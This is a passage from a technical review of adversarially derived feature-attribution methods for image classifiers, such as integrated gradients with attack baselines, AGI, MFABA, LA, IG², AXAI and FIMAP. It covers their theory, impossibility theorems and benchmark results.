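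Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output near zero and no visible signal, such as a black image. They advised against using an adversarial example because its hidden pattern could show up in the scores. Sarpong and Commey don't regard dependence on the baseline as a flaw, as long as researchers report which one they used, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. This defence is fair, but it weakens the claim that the theory identifies one correct answer. The proofs that only integrated gradients obeys the rules also assume that the baseline has already been chosen. An attack map needs no baseline, but it does need a norm, and the choice of norm can change the map as much as the choice of baseline can change the scores.

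Shapley values also require choosing what it means for a feature to be absent. The software can replace the feature with a baseline value, or average over its likely values given the features that are present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

If two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the left pixel and an equally accurate one on the right. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The theorem also applies to attack maps. Averaging the scores over many networks makes them stable but leaves the order within a group of correlated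 features undecided.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps only linearity from these rules and calls completeness and sensitivity overly restrictive. By that standard, the plain gradient's two failures in the table would no longer count, but FGM would still fail because it breaks linearity.

### The impossibility theorems

The strongest evidence against the rules comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It considers a user who wants to know how a limited change in one feature would affect the output, for example whether a higher income would raise the chance of getting a loan.

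A score that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. For example, a model with one feature might have f(0) = 0 at the baseline and f(1) = 1 at the input. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at 1, however f behaves elsewhere. If f rises steadily and reaches 1.1 at x = 1.1, its gradient at the input is 1, so raising the feature slightly increases the output. If f instead climbs to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls steadily through 1 at x = 1 to 0.9 at x = 1.1, its gradient at the input is −1, and the same change lowers the output.

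To extend this to many features, Bilodeau and colleagues used a rule that they also call linearity, although it differs from the one in the table. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score may depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP obey both this rule and completeness. For any such method, they proved that however a user reads the scores to tell any two local behaviours apart, the guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed the worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem applies when the model could be any of a wide range of piecewise linear functions, including those that ReLU networks can compute, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

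Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether the problem also arises outside the worst case. They proved that for the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested how well attributions predict whether raising the feature increases the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, however, all the methods were about as good as guessing, so the experiments don't support gradient maps there.

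Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient can always show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, while complete and linear methods cannot be relied on to show this. The guarantee does not apply to a normalised attack map, because normalising removes the strength of the effect.

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that it was designed to divide up an output, not to predict the effect of changes, and the theorem does not apply to that use. But people also read the scores as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both rules, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.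 The theorem shows that satisfying the rules does not help a method predict the effect of changes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the doubts to gradients. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the original prediction alone does. For tabular data, they proved that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope can change immediately after the point where it was measured. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Any finite number of such explanations is also uninformative. Both methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, it is enough to know a limit on the gradient's length and on how fast it can change. An ℓ2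 attack map also depends less on the budget when the gradient changes slowly, so the check at several budgets is relevant to both budget dependence and informativeness, although it cannot prove a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

Günther and colleagues also found that two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. One is a set of limits on the features within which the model always makes the same prediction, and the other is a minimum-norm perturbation. If an input is the closest one with a different label, every closer input has the original label. For the three-pixel image, this rules out a change of prediction within a distance of 0.092. Attacks such as DeepFool and PGD find a nearby input without proving that it is the closest, so they establish only the label of that input. Even when the perturbation is minimal, the guarantee depends on its length, which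 normalising the heatmap removes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. This works but can be slow. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether changes of 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, even if the output is known to change no faster than the input. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An attack also runs the model on altered inputs, but it uses gradients to choose them, so it needs far fewer. If the attack succeeds, the user knows for certain that the output can change. No set of attribution scores can establish this for an arbitrary network.

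## What is gained by adding up gradients on the way to an adversarial example?

Integrated gradients need a baseline, and an attack can supply one. The adversarial example depends on both the network and the image, so the user no longer has to justify choosing a black, grey or white baseline. Several methods use an attack to find the baseline, the path of integration or both. They multiply each change that the attack makes by the gradient at that point and add up the products. In theory, the scores then account for the whole change in the output, which those in a plain attack map do not, but the heatmap itself may improve much less.

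### In one linear region and beyond

Suppose the original image x and the adversarial example x + δ lie in the same linear region, where the margin has the gradient w. The gradient is constant between the two images, so the integrated gradients score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ)) wᵢ = −δᵢwᵢ.

For a minimum-norm ℓ2 attack, δ = −M(x)w / ‖w‖₂², and the score is M(x)wᵢ² / ‖w‖₂². For FGSM, δ = −ε sign(w), and the score is ε|wᵢ|. The three-pixel image, with its margin of 0.42, gives:

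| Attack that supplies the baseline | Scores | Total | Normalised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm ℓ2 | (0.32, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.42 | (1, 0.25, 0.06) |
| FGM, ε = 0.1 | (0.35, 0.09, 0.02) | 0.458 | (1, 0.25, 0.06) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | (1, 0.5, 0.25) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | (0.04, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.07 | (1, 0.5, 0.25) |

Each total equals the fall in the margin, so completeness holds. Increasing ε tenfold multiplies the total by ten but leaves the normalised map unchanged.

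The ℓ2 baselines give the same picture as a squared ℓ2 attack map, which needs no integration. FGSM benefits more, because its perturbation is the same size at every pixel and multiplying it by the gradient restores the ranking of the pixels. For an ℓp attack with p between 1 and infinity, the score is proportional to |wᵢ|^(p/(p−1)), so the choice of norm still controls the map's contrast.

Although these scores are complete, they add up to a different quantity than scores computed from a black baseline. If pixel 1 is black, it scores zero against a black image but 0.32 against the minimum-norm adversarial example. No score can be negative, because every change in the attack lowers the margin. The scores therefore don't distinguish pixels that count against the predicted class from pixels that support it.

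The pictures stay the same if the linear score passes through a curved output function such as a sigmoid, because that function multiplies every pixel's slope by the same factor at each point of the path. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) gives integrated gradients in closed form for such one-layer networks and notes that sparse weights produce sparse scores.

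Integrating gradients adds information to the saliency map when the gradient changes direction along the path. For the earlier two-pixel loss, 2a + b + 2b², the one-step ℓ2 attack map is (1, 0.5) at every ε. Integrating along this perturbation gives (1, 0.25) when ε is close to 0, (1, 0.27) at ε = 0.1 and (1, 0.47) at ε = 1. The integrated map depends on ε because pixel 2's slope gets steeper along the path. Integrating along the most damaging perturbation of size 1 gives (0.30, 1), which ranks pixel 2 first.

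### From a new baseline to a new path

In 2021, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta introduced boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which searches for an adversarial example at the decision boundary and integrates gradients along the straight line from there to the image. If the search finds the nearest boundary point within a linear region, the resulting map equals the squared ℓ2 map.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, replaced the straight line as well. Their method, AGI, works as follows:

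1. Pick another class at random and compute the gradient of its probability.
2. Change every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises this probability.
3. Multiply each change by the gradient of the original class's probability, reverse the sign and add the result to the pixel's score.
4. Repeat until the network predicts the chosen class or the attack reaches a step limit.
5. Do the same for other classes, 20 in total on ImageNet, and add up the scores.

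Pan and colleagues use several classes because the class probabilities sum to 1. The gradient for the original class is therefore the negative of the sum of all the others, and what supports one class counts against the rest. They assume without proof that this extends from the gradients at one image to whole paths.

They use the curved path because they think distance should be measured in the network's last hidden layer, not in pixels. They argue that following the gradient traces a straight line in that layer, but this is not true in general. Suppose two hidden units contain 3x₁ and x₂, and the output is their sum. The shortest path to a lower output in the hidden layer changes both units equally. But the pixel gradient is (3, 1), and a step along it changes the units in the ratio 9 : 1.

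AGI's algorithm also differs from its definition in that it follows only the gradient's signs, not the gradient itself. Pan and colleagues chose the signs to make crossing the boundary easier. For the three-pixel image, with two classes and a linear margin, the definition would give (1, 0.25, 0.06) and the algorithm gives (1, 0.5, 0.25).

*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of gradient computations. The method starts from the original image, takes steps that increase the loss, and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The steps follow the gradient in the "sharp" version and the signs of the gradient in the "smooth" version. For each step, MFABA multiplies the change in a pixel by the average of the gradients at the start and end of the step. The attack has to compute these gradients anyway, so the attribution adds almost no computation.

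MFABA uses class probabilities instead of raw scores. Zhu and colleagues illustrate why with three classes whose raw scores change from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction switches from the third class to the second. The third class's raw score rises, but its probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338, and this loss of confidence is what the attribution is meant to explain.

AttEXplore, a later method by the same group, uses attacks that also fool other networks. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) alter the image's frequencies as well as its pixels to cross boundaries that different networks share. They reason that a single network's exact boundary is rough, so the smallest perturbation across it is unreliable. Their extended version, AttEXplore++, substitutes stronger transferable attacks, one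 of which computes integrated gradients at every step to choose its direction. The attack continues for a fixed number of steps even after the prediction has changed. A transferable attack is likely to miss features that matter only to the network being explained.

Local Attribution (LA) stays close to the original image. In *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) let pixel i move by at most xᵢ/s, where s sets the size of the local space. In each round, the algorithm computes the gradient at the latest altered image, then takes a sign step of half the permitted size from the original image. It adds the size of that step times the absolute gradient to the pixel's score. A second phase attacks towards other classes. These attacks lower the loss for the target class, so the algorithm subtracts the corresponding amounts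 from the score.

LA needs no black baseline, but its pixel limits have much of the same effect. If the loss is linear, each round of the first phase adds xᵢ|wᵢ|/(2s) to pixel i. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give xᵢwᵢ, so the two heatmaps are identical once the signs are removed, and a black pixel scores zero in both.

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) choose a real image of another class as the reference. They alter the original image step by step until its activations in the last hidden layer resemble the reference's. Unlike an ordinary attack, they don't limit the total change. The final image becomes the baseline, and IG² adds up the gradients of the original class's output along the path to it. Zhuo and Ge average the result over about ten references because the reference's class affects the map.

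The methods differ most in when they stop and how many gradients they need:

| Method | What ends the path | Size setting | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | The decision boundary | None | The search, plus 30 to 200 for the line |
| AGI | The chosen class, or a step limit | Step of 0.05 | 40 for each step, with 20 classes |
| MFABA | A new prediction, or 50 steps | Step of 0.01 | Usually 3 to 10 |
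| AttEXplore | A fixed number of steps | Budget of 16 | Depends on the attack |
| LA | 20 or 30 rounds for each class | s = 20 | About 420 or 630 |
| IG² | 500 steps on ImageNet | ℓ2 step of 1,024 | About 10,000, with ten references |

The IG² step applies to pixel values from 0 to 255. A step spread evenly over a 299 by 299 colour image changes each value by about 2, so 500 steps can change the image far more than an invisible perturbation would. Computing several references together shortens the running time, which Zhuo and Ge put at 10 to 20 times that of integrated gradients.

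### Do the scores add up?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, put most of these methods into one formula, which multiplies each pixel's change at each step by the gradient and adds the result to a running score. They argue that, under this formula, any rule for moving the image satisfies completeness and sensitivity, and that following gradients ensures implementation invariance. The developers of AGI and IG² also claim completeness for their methods, while the proofs for MFABA and LA focus on sensitivity and implementation invariance.

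The completeness proof in *ABE* treats the linear approximation of each step as exact. That is correct for infinitely small steps along a smooth path, but an attack takes finite steps, and the network has kinks. An example from Zhuo and Ge shows how large the error can be. They consider the function

f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1)

at (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 3 and x₂ nothing. The IG² path first lowers x₁ to 2, then lowers the two features alternately until it reaches (0, 1), where f = 0. Now x₂ also gets a score, which Zhuo and Ge consider more reasonable.

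However, the scores don't add up to the change in f if the software uses the gradient at the start of each small step. Each feature moves only while its slope is 1, so x₁ scores 3 and x₂ scores 2, a total of 5, although f has fallen by only 3. Smaller steps don't help, because the path keeps crossing the same kink. MFABA corrects the total by averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step. After the path reaches the kink, each moving feature has a slope of 1 at the start of its step and 0 at the end, so the scores become 2 and 1.

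For MFABA, Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch between the total score and the actual change in the loss. Averaging the two gradients lowered this mismatch from 0.102 to 0.042 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and from 0.021 to 0.012 for an ImageNet network. The printed formula gives 1 for a perfect match, so these figures are presumably relative errors.

Completeness is also a weaker guarantee when the method chooses its own baseline than when the user fixes one in advance. The AGI and MFABA papers both criticise plain gradients using the earlier function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2. But AGI and MFABA also follow gradients, so they would never leave that point, and x would still score zero. That score would satisfy completeness, because the baseline would be identical to the input and the difference in output would be zero. Real networks rarely have a gradient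 of exactly zero, and a sign step is equally long however small the gradient is, so the attack can usually leave a nearly flat region.

In AGI and LA, each path has its own adversarial example, so the combined scores add up to a sum of many output changes instead of the difference from one baseline. In *ABE*, Zhu and colleagues therefore describe both methods as complete only locally. IG² weakens a different rule, implementation invariance. Because two networks can compute the same output from different hidden activations, Zhuo and Ge apply the rule only to networks whose chosen hidden layers also agree.

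The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that are both complete and linear. In *ABE*, Zhu and colleagues argue that attack-based methods are not linear and so must do better than random guessing. This does not follow, because a method outside the theorem's scope may still do no better than random guessing. Some attack-based methods also meet the linearity condition, which requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's score depends only on its own function. An attack that takes a fixed number of sign steps on the model's output meets this condition.

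Small perturbations have a better defence, because the theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and a small attack stays within that range. In the limit, the FGSM scores are ε|wᵢ|, which is the sensitivity the user wants to know, but a plain gradient would be enough to find it.

### What the tests found

In the LA paper, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They also corrected a fault in the code that earlier work had used for insertion and deletion. That code ranked the values in each colour channel separately, while the corrected version ranks all the values together. These are the results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with speeds from *ABE*:

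| Method | Insertion, old code | Insertion, corrected | Deletion, corrected | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.145 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 11.86 |
| Plain gradient | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.085 | 24.76 |
| BIG | 0.290 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.13 |
| MFABA | 0.320 | 0.146 | 0.083 | 8.83 |
| AttEXplore | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| AGI | 0.501 | 0.415 | 0.062 | 0.06 |
| LA | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.049 | 0.04 |

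MFABA is barely better than a plain gradient, as expected from the linear case. In a linear region, one version of MFABA produces w² and the other |w|. Both rank the pixels in the same order as the gradient's absolute values, and the insertion and deletion tests use only the order. The two versions' scores differed by less than 0.005 on all three networks that Zhu and colleagues tested, which supports this explanation.

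The MFABA paper reports a much larger advantage over the plain gradient on ResNet-50, with an insertion score of 0.324 against 0.144. Its scores for integrated gradients and BIG almost match the old-code column above, so the images and the scoring were probably the same. Only the plain gradient's score more than doubled in the later paper. The later code may have used the gradient of a different output or treated the signs differently. Either way, much of MFABA's reported advantage over the plain gradient came from how the researchers had implemented that baseline.

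AGI, AttEXplore and LA did much better than the plain gradient on insertion, so the linear case cannot explain their results. All three process far fewer images per second than MFABA, and AGI and LA combine gradients from many altered images and several target classes. LA's insertion score rose with the number of rounds before levelling off, which suggests that sampling many points matters more than reaching the boundary once. LA also did better when each pixel's perturbation limit was proportional to its value than when all limits were equal. Proportional limits favour bright pixels, which change an image the most if the insertion test starts from a black canvas.

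Integrated gradients had the best deletion score in the table. Zhu and colleagues give the insertion score more weight, arguing that a ranking loses its meaning once the important pixels have been removed. The same objection applies to the start of the insertion test, when most of the important pixels are still missing.

The speed comparison also depends on the test. In the MFABA paper, MFABA explained 51.6 ImageNet images per second on ResNet-50, compared with 6.8 for integrated gradients, when each method processed as many images at once as the hardware allowed. In *ABE*, MFABA was slower than integrated gradients, and LA took about 300 times as long per image as integrated gradients.

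*ABE* covers more methods and tasks, but its image scores are within about 0.001 of the LA paper's old-code results, so they apparently include the fault that the group had already corrected. Of the 15 methods *ABE* tested on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score, 0.614, and ran at 144 images per second. Its deletion score, 0.163, was much worse than LA's 0.047.

On text, the attack-based methods lost most of their advantage. For two classifiers that judged whether film reviews were positive, integrated gradients had deletion scores of 0.095 and 0.102, while AGI scored 0.598 and 0.902 and LA scored 0.823 and 0.791. Integrated gradients also had higher insertion scores than both methods.

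Zhuo and Ge compared IG² with a different set of methods on ImageNet, using Inception-v3. In the test that restores the highest-ranked pixels to the image, IG² scored 0.656, expected integrated gradients (which averages over real images as baselines) scored 0.557, and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.476. In the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, IG² and expected integrated gradients nearly tied, at 0.115 and 0.116.

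They also separated the effect of the baseline from that of the path. The task was to find defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers:

| Baseline and path | Agreement with annotated defects (AUC) | Score as pixels return |
|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| IG² baseline, straight line | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| IG² baseline, IG² path | 0.849 | 0.898 |

The change of baseline accounts for nearly all of the improvement in locating defects, while the change of path accounts for most of the improvement measured as pixels are restored. In this test, a user who only wanted to locate a defect could have kept the straight path.

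Most of this evidence comes from people with a method to promote. Zhiyu Zhu is the first author of the papers on MFABA, AttEXplore, LA and *ABE*, and one of AGI's inventors is also an author of the MFABA paper. Their comparisons leave out IG², and Zhuo and Ge's leave out AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore and LA. The groups have released their code, so others can check their results. Zhu's group has also re-examined its own work, and the LA paper includes a correction that lowered the scores of the group's earlier methods.

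### How far should the attack go?

LA's developers object to the intermediate images at which other methods compute gradients. In their example, the midpoint between an input of (6, 8, 6, 10) and a baseline of zeros is (3, 4, 3, 5), which the network would probably never encounter in use, so its gradient there may be meaningless. They extend the objection to long attacks, because once an attack has destroyed the features of a cat, the gradients of the remaining pixels no longer show how much those pixels mattered in the original picture.

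The objection is reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues' definition does not capture it. They call an altered image out of distribution if the network no longer makes the original prediction. By that standard, a real photograph of a dog would be out of distribution when the original shows a cat, and an unnatural pattern that the network still labels "cat" would be acceptable. LA's own images may also be out of distribution by this definition, because with s = 20 a half-step changes a white pixel by about six brightness levels, and attacks of that size often fool ordinary ImageNet networks.

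Zhuo and Ge agree that ordinary adversarial examples make unrealistic baselines, but their solution is to perturb the image further, until its activations inside the network resemble those of another class. They say this baseline stays close to real data. But similar activations do not guarantee a realistic picture, and on the wafer maps the difference between the original and the baseline was very noisy on irrelevant pixels. Multiplying by the gradient of the original class removed much of this noise, which is a practical reason to integrate gradients rather than display the perturbation itself.

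Experiments that varied the perturbation size had inconsistent results. LA's insertion score on Inception-v3 peaked at s = 10, twice the range used in the main comparison. But s also sets the number of target classes in LA's pseudocode, so the experiment may have changed both the range and the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues tested AttEXplore with perturbation budgets of 8, 16 and 24. As the budget grew, the original method got worse on conventional convolutional networks, but versions with two other attacks generally improved. With IG², small steps gave cleaner maps that missed parts of the object, while large steps covered the object but added noise.

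The choice of attack mattered more than the random seed. In the AttEXplore framework, the insertion score on MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolutions with attention, ranged from 0.396 to 0.636 across nine attacks. Three random seeds gave nearly the same scores for most attacks, although maps with equal scores can highlight different pixels. AttEXplore++ uses different attacks for different networks, and its reported scores match those of the best or nearly the best attack on each network. If the researchers chose the attacks from these same results, part of its average gain of 7.57% over AttEXplore comes from that selection.

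Pan and colleagues defend adversarial baselines by arguing that the nearest image of another class is well defined, while the choice of a black or blurred image is subjective. The exact minimum-norm example is well defined once the user has chosen a norm and a target class. However, the attacks in these methods only approximate that example, or do not aim for it at all, and their results depend on the step size, the stopping rule and the sampled classes. A user who switches from a black baseline to an attack therefore replaces one visible choice with several settings that do not appear in the heatmap.

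## How do cheap attack maps compare with LIME, SHAP and a plain gradient in tests?

Attack maps need much less computation than LIME or SHAP. A plain gradient needs even less, but researchers have usually compared attack maps only with the slower methods. These tests therefore provide good evidence that attack maps are fast, but very little that they explain a network better than a single gradient does.

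### AXAI

The clearest attempt to use an attack in place of LIME and SHAP is AXAI, which Rahnama and Tseng (2021) introduced in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*. They reason that anyone who knows how to fool a network must know something about what it relies on. AXAI works as follows:

1. Attack the image with PGD under an ℓ2 budget, using 20 steps.
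2. Subtract the original image. Keep the most negative 15% of the changes and the most positive 15%, and discard the rest.
3. Divide the image into segments of similar colour with QuickShift, the algorithm that LIME also uses.
4. Divide the number of kept changes in each segment by the segment's size.
5. Show the K segments with the highest densities, where the user chooses K.

The cut-offs in step 2 are percentiles, so doubling the whole perturbation doesn't change which pixels AXAI keeps. If the budget doesn't affect the attack's direction, it doesn't affect AXAI's result either. FGSM would not work here because it changes pixels by equal amounts, which a percentile cannot separate.

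Counting the extreme changes also ignores differences in their size. Suppose an image has 20 pixels in three segments, and the six extreme changes fall on three pixels of a 4-pixel segment and three pixels of a 10-pixel segment. The densities are 0.75, 0.3 and 0, even if the changes in the larger segment are ten times as big as those in the smaller one. If an attack scattered its changes at random, every segment would have a density near 0.3, and small segments would fill the top of the ranking because their densities vary most by chance.

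Rahnama and Tseng chose 15% by experiment. They took successful attacks, restricted them to the most extreme pixels, and widened the selection until the prediction changed, which took about 15% at each end on average. They also measured accuracy when the attack could alter only the extremes or only the middle:

| Cut-off at each end | ImageNet, extremes attacked | ImageNet, middle attacked | CIFAR-10, extremes attacked | CIFAR-10, middle attacked |
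|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The first row is weaker support than it looks, because an ℓ2 attack on any linear model would produce a similar contrast. In such an attack, each change is proportional to the gradient, so its effect on the loss is proportional to the square of the change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the most extreme 30% account for 78% of the rise in the loss. The experiment therefore confirms that big changes affect the loss more than small ones, but it provides little evidence about whether the chosen segments matter. One CIFAR-10 figure is also probably wrong, since accuracy should not rise from 0.26 to 0.50 when the attack can alter 90% of the values instead of 80%.

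Much of the paper analyses the histogram of the changes, which is roughly symmetric and has a similar shape for most images. The similar shape is a reason to use the same percentile for every image. However, the histogram doesn't show where the changes are, and shuffling all the pixels would leave it unchanged.

In a more direct test on ImageNet, Rahnama and Tseng blurred the five segments that AXAI ranked highest in every test image, and accuracy fell to 43%. The standard version of the network they used, ResNet-34, classifies about 73% of the images correctly, so this was a drop of roughly 30 points. Blurring the sixth to tenth segments lowered accuracy by 22%, so AXAI seems to rank the segments in the right order, at least between these two groups. But Rahnama and Tseng did not blur random segments of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from AXAI's choice of segments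 and how much from blurring that much of the picture.

The agreement with LIME and SHAP was judged by eye, from a few pictures. In a photograph of an Egyptian cat, all three methods highlighted the area around the eyes. Such matches are weaker evidence than they look, because methods can overlap by chance. If one method picks ten of an image's 80 segments at random and another picks five, they will share at least one segment about half the time.

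A mismatch between AXAI and LIME would not prove much either, because they explain slightly different things. In one example, the attack changed "convertible" to "sports car", and AXAI highlighted the car's doors. Blurring the doors also changed the prediction to "sports car". The wheels matter for recognising a car, but they don't distinguish a convertible from a sports car, so changing them would have done little to help the attack. LIME scores segments by their effect on the probability of the predicted class, regardless of which class would replace it.

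### The missing control

A fair test of AXAI would include a comparison with the plain gradient of the loss, which takes one backward pass to compute and can go through steps 2 to 5 exactly as a perturbation does. If the gradient picks the same segments, the attack adds nothing to the explanation.

Rahnama and Tseng came close to running this test. For one ImageNet photograph, they replaced PGD with FGM and got exactly the same segments. An FGM perturbation is the gradient multiplied by a constant, which the percentile cut-offs remove, so AXAI with FGM is the plain gradient pooled over segments. The match, which they present as a sign that AXAI is consistent, therefore means that the other 19 PGD steps made no difference in that example. With about 50 times as many segments, the results for 10 and 40 PGD steps differed slightly. Extra steps may therefore affect fine detail, but one photograph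 is not enough to tell whether they improve it.

In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues remove the neurons that contribute least to the prediction for each image, then compute the gradient of the pruned network. This takes two backward passes. They also searched for the ℓ2-limited perturbation that raises the pruned network's output most, and report that the gradient worked just as well for attribution as more accurate solutions to this search.

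Khakzar and colleagues used a test called remove-and-retrain, which removes the highlighted pixels from every image in a dataset, retrains the network on the altered images and measures the loss in accuracy. By this measure, the pixels highlighted by the unpruned network's gradient had minimal importance. They found that changing the network helped a great deal, but solving the attack more exactly did not.

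### Cost in gradient computations

Running times depend on hardware and software, so it helps to count passes through the network as well. A gradient computation consists of a forward and a backward pass, and takes about as long as three forward passes. The times below are for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, on a laptop processor and on a data-centre graphics processor:

| Method | Gradient computations per image | CPU | GPU |
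|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, or AXAI with FGM | 1 | | |
| AXAI with PGD | 20 | 6.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | | |
| SHAP's gradient explainer | one per sample, probably 100 or more | 35 s | 3.8 s |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | equivalent to about 330 | 105 s | 5.8 s |

SHAP's gradient explainer combines Shapley values with integrated gradients. Rahnama and Tseng don't say how many samples it used, but AXAI's 20 gradients took at most 0.33 seconds each. At that rate, 35 seconds is enough for about 106 gradients.

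LIME took 16 times as long as AXAI on the CPU, close to the ratio of 17 expected from the counts, but only 3.4 times as long on the GPU. The network runs much faster on the GPU, but the segmentation still runs mainly on the CPU, and Rahnama and Tseng name it as the main bottleneck. Using a pooled gradient instead would therefore save most of AXAI's time on a CPU but much less on a GPU. The gap between AXAI and LIME also depends on the settings. With 60 samples, LIME would need about as much computation as AXAI, though its scores would be noisier.

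### Training a network to produce the perturbations

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, reduce the cost per explanation further by training a network to produce the perturbations. A surrogate network first learns to imitate the classifier. A second network g then learns to turn any input x into a perturbation g(x) by minimising

loss of the surrogate on x + g(x), with the label flipped, + λ‖g(x)‖₂².

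The first term pushes the input across the decision boundary, and the second keeps the perturbation small. After training, each explanation takes one forward pass through a small network. The surrogate supplies the gradients, so the classifier doesn't need any. The tests used random forests, which most attacks in this field cannot handle.

On a synthetic dataset with two features, LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.0132 seconds to explain all of them. Including training, FIMAP took a quarter of LIME's time, but LIME would have been faster for fewer than about 500 points. Excluding training, FIMAP was about 16,000 times as fast as LIME. This is a difference of four orders of magnitude, although Chapman-Rounds and colleagues report five.

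Once their signs were reversed, the perturbations agreed well with LIME's coefficients, and the average cosine similarity was 0.936. Leaving out the shortest 10% of the perturbations raised it to 0.964. The points with those short perturbations lay along the decision boundary, so a user can take a short perturbation as a sign that the classification was close.

However, a test with only two features is easy, and the comparison again leaves out a plain gradient. The surrogate is differentiable, so computing its gradient would have taken one backward pass.

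FIMAP also produced readable pictures for a forest that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. It partly erased the left-hand strokes of the 8s and partly filled the gaps in the 3s. By contrast, people could make little sense of the FGSM perturbation for 3s and 7s. One possible reason is that FIMAP uses a single network to perturb thousands of digits, which favours changes that work on many of them. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues did not compare these pictures with LIME's.

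The perturbations explain the surrogate, which may differ from the classifier. The surrogate matched the forest on 98% of the digits but only 88% of the records in a census income dataset. In one census example, the perturbation changed a man's race from Black to White and added 4.5 years to his age and 2.7 hours to his working week, after which the forest predicted a high income. Whether race or age looks like the larger change depends on two penalty weights that the user sets, one for categories and one for numbers.

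An explainer can be trained in advance without attacks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank the parts of an image by importance, and reports ImageNet results that match or beat those of methods that run a separate optimisation for every image. Three refinement steps per image improved these results further.

### What deletion and insertion reward

Many of the scores in this field, including those for Elliott and colleagues' attack maps and for the path methods, come from the deletion and insertion tests. Both tests replace pixels, which produces images unlike any in the network's training data. If the class probability falls, the removed pixels may have been important, or the network may only be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of image.

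The replacement value also affects which map scores best. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), the paper that introduced Greedy-AS, points out that removal tests favour features whose values are far from the replacement, because those features change most. Take a linear score of 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and an image with the values (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). Replacing each pixel in turn with black (0) lowers the score by 0.4, 1.8 and 0.5, so the best map ranks pixel 2 first. If the test instead adds noise with the same average to every pixel, the expected changes are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the best map ranks pixel 1 first.

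Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this for linear models in general. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input have the best possible deletion scores when deleted pixels are replaced with black, while the plain gradient does when noise is added instead. So even for linear models, the choice of replacement determines whether integrated gradients, which is theoretically grounded, scores better than the plain gradient, which takes less computation.

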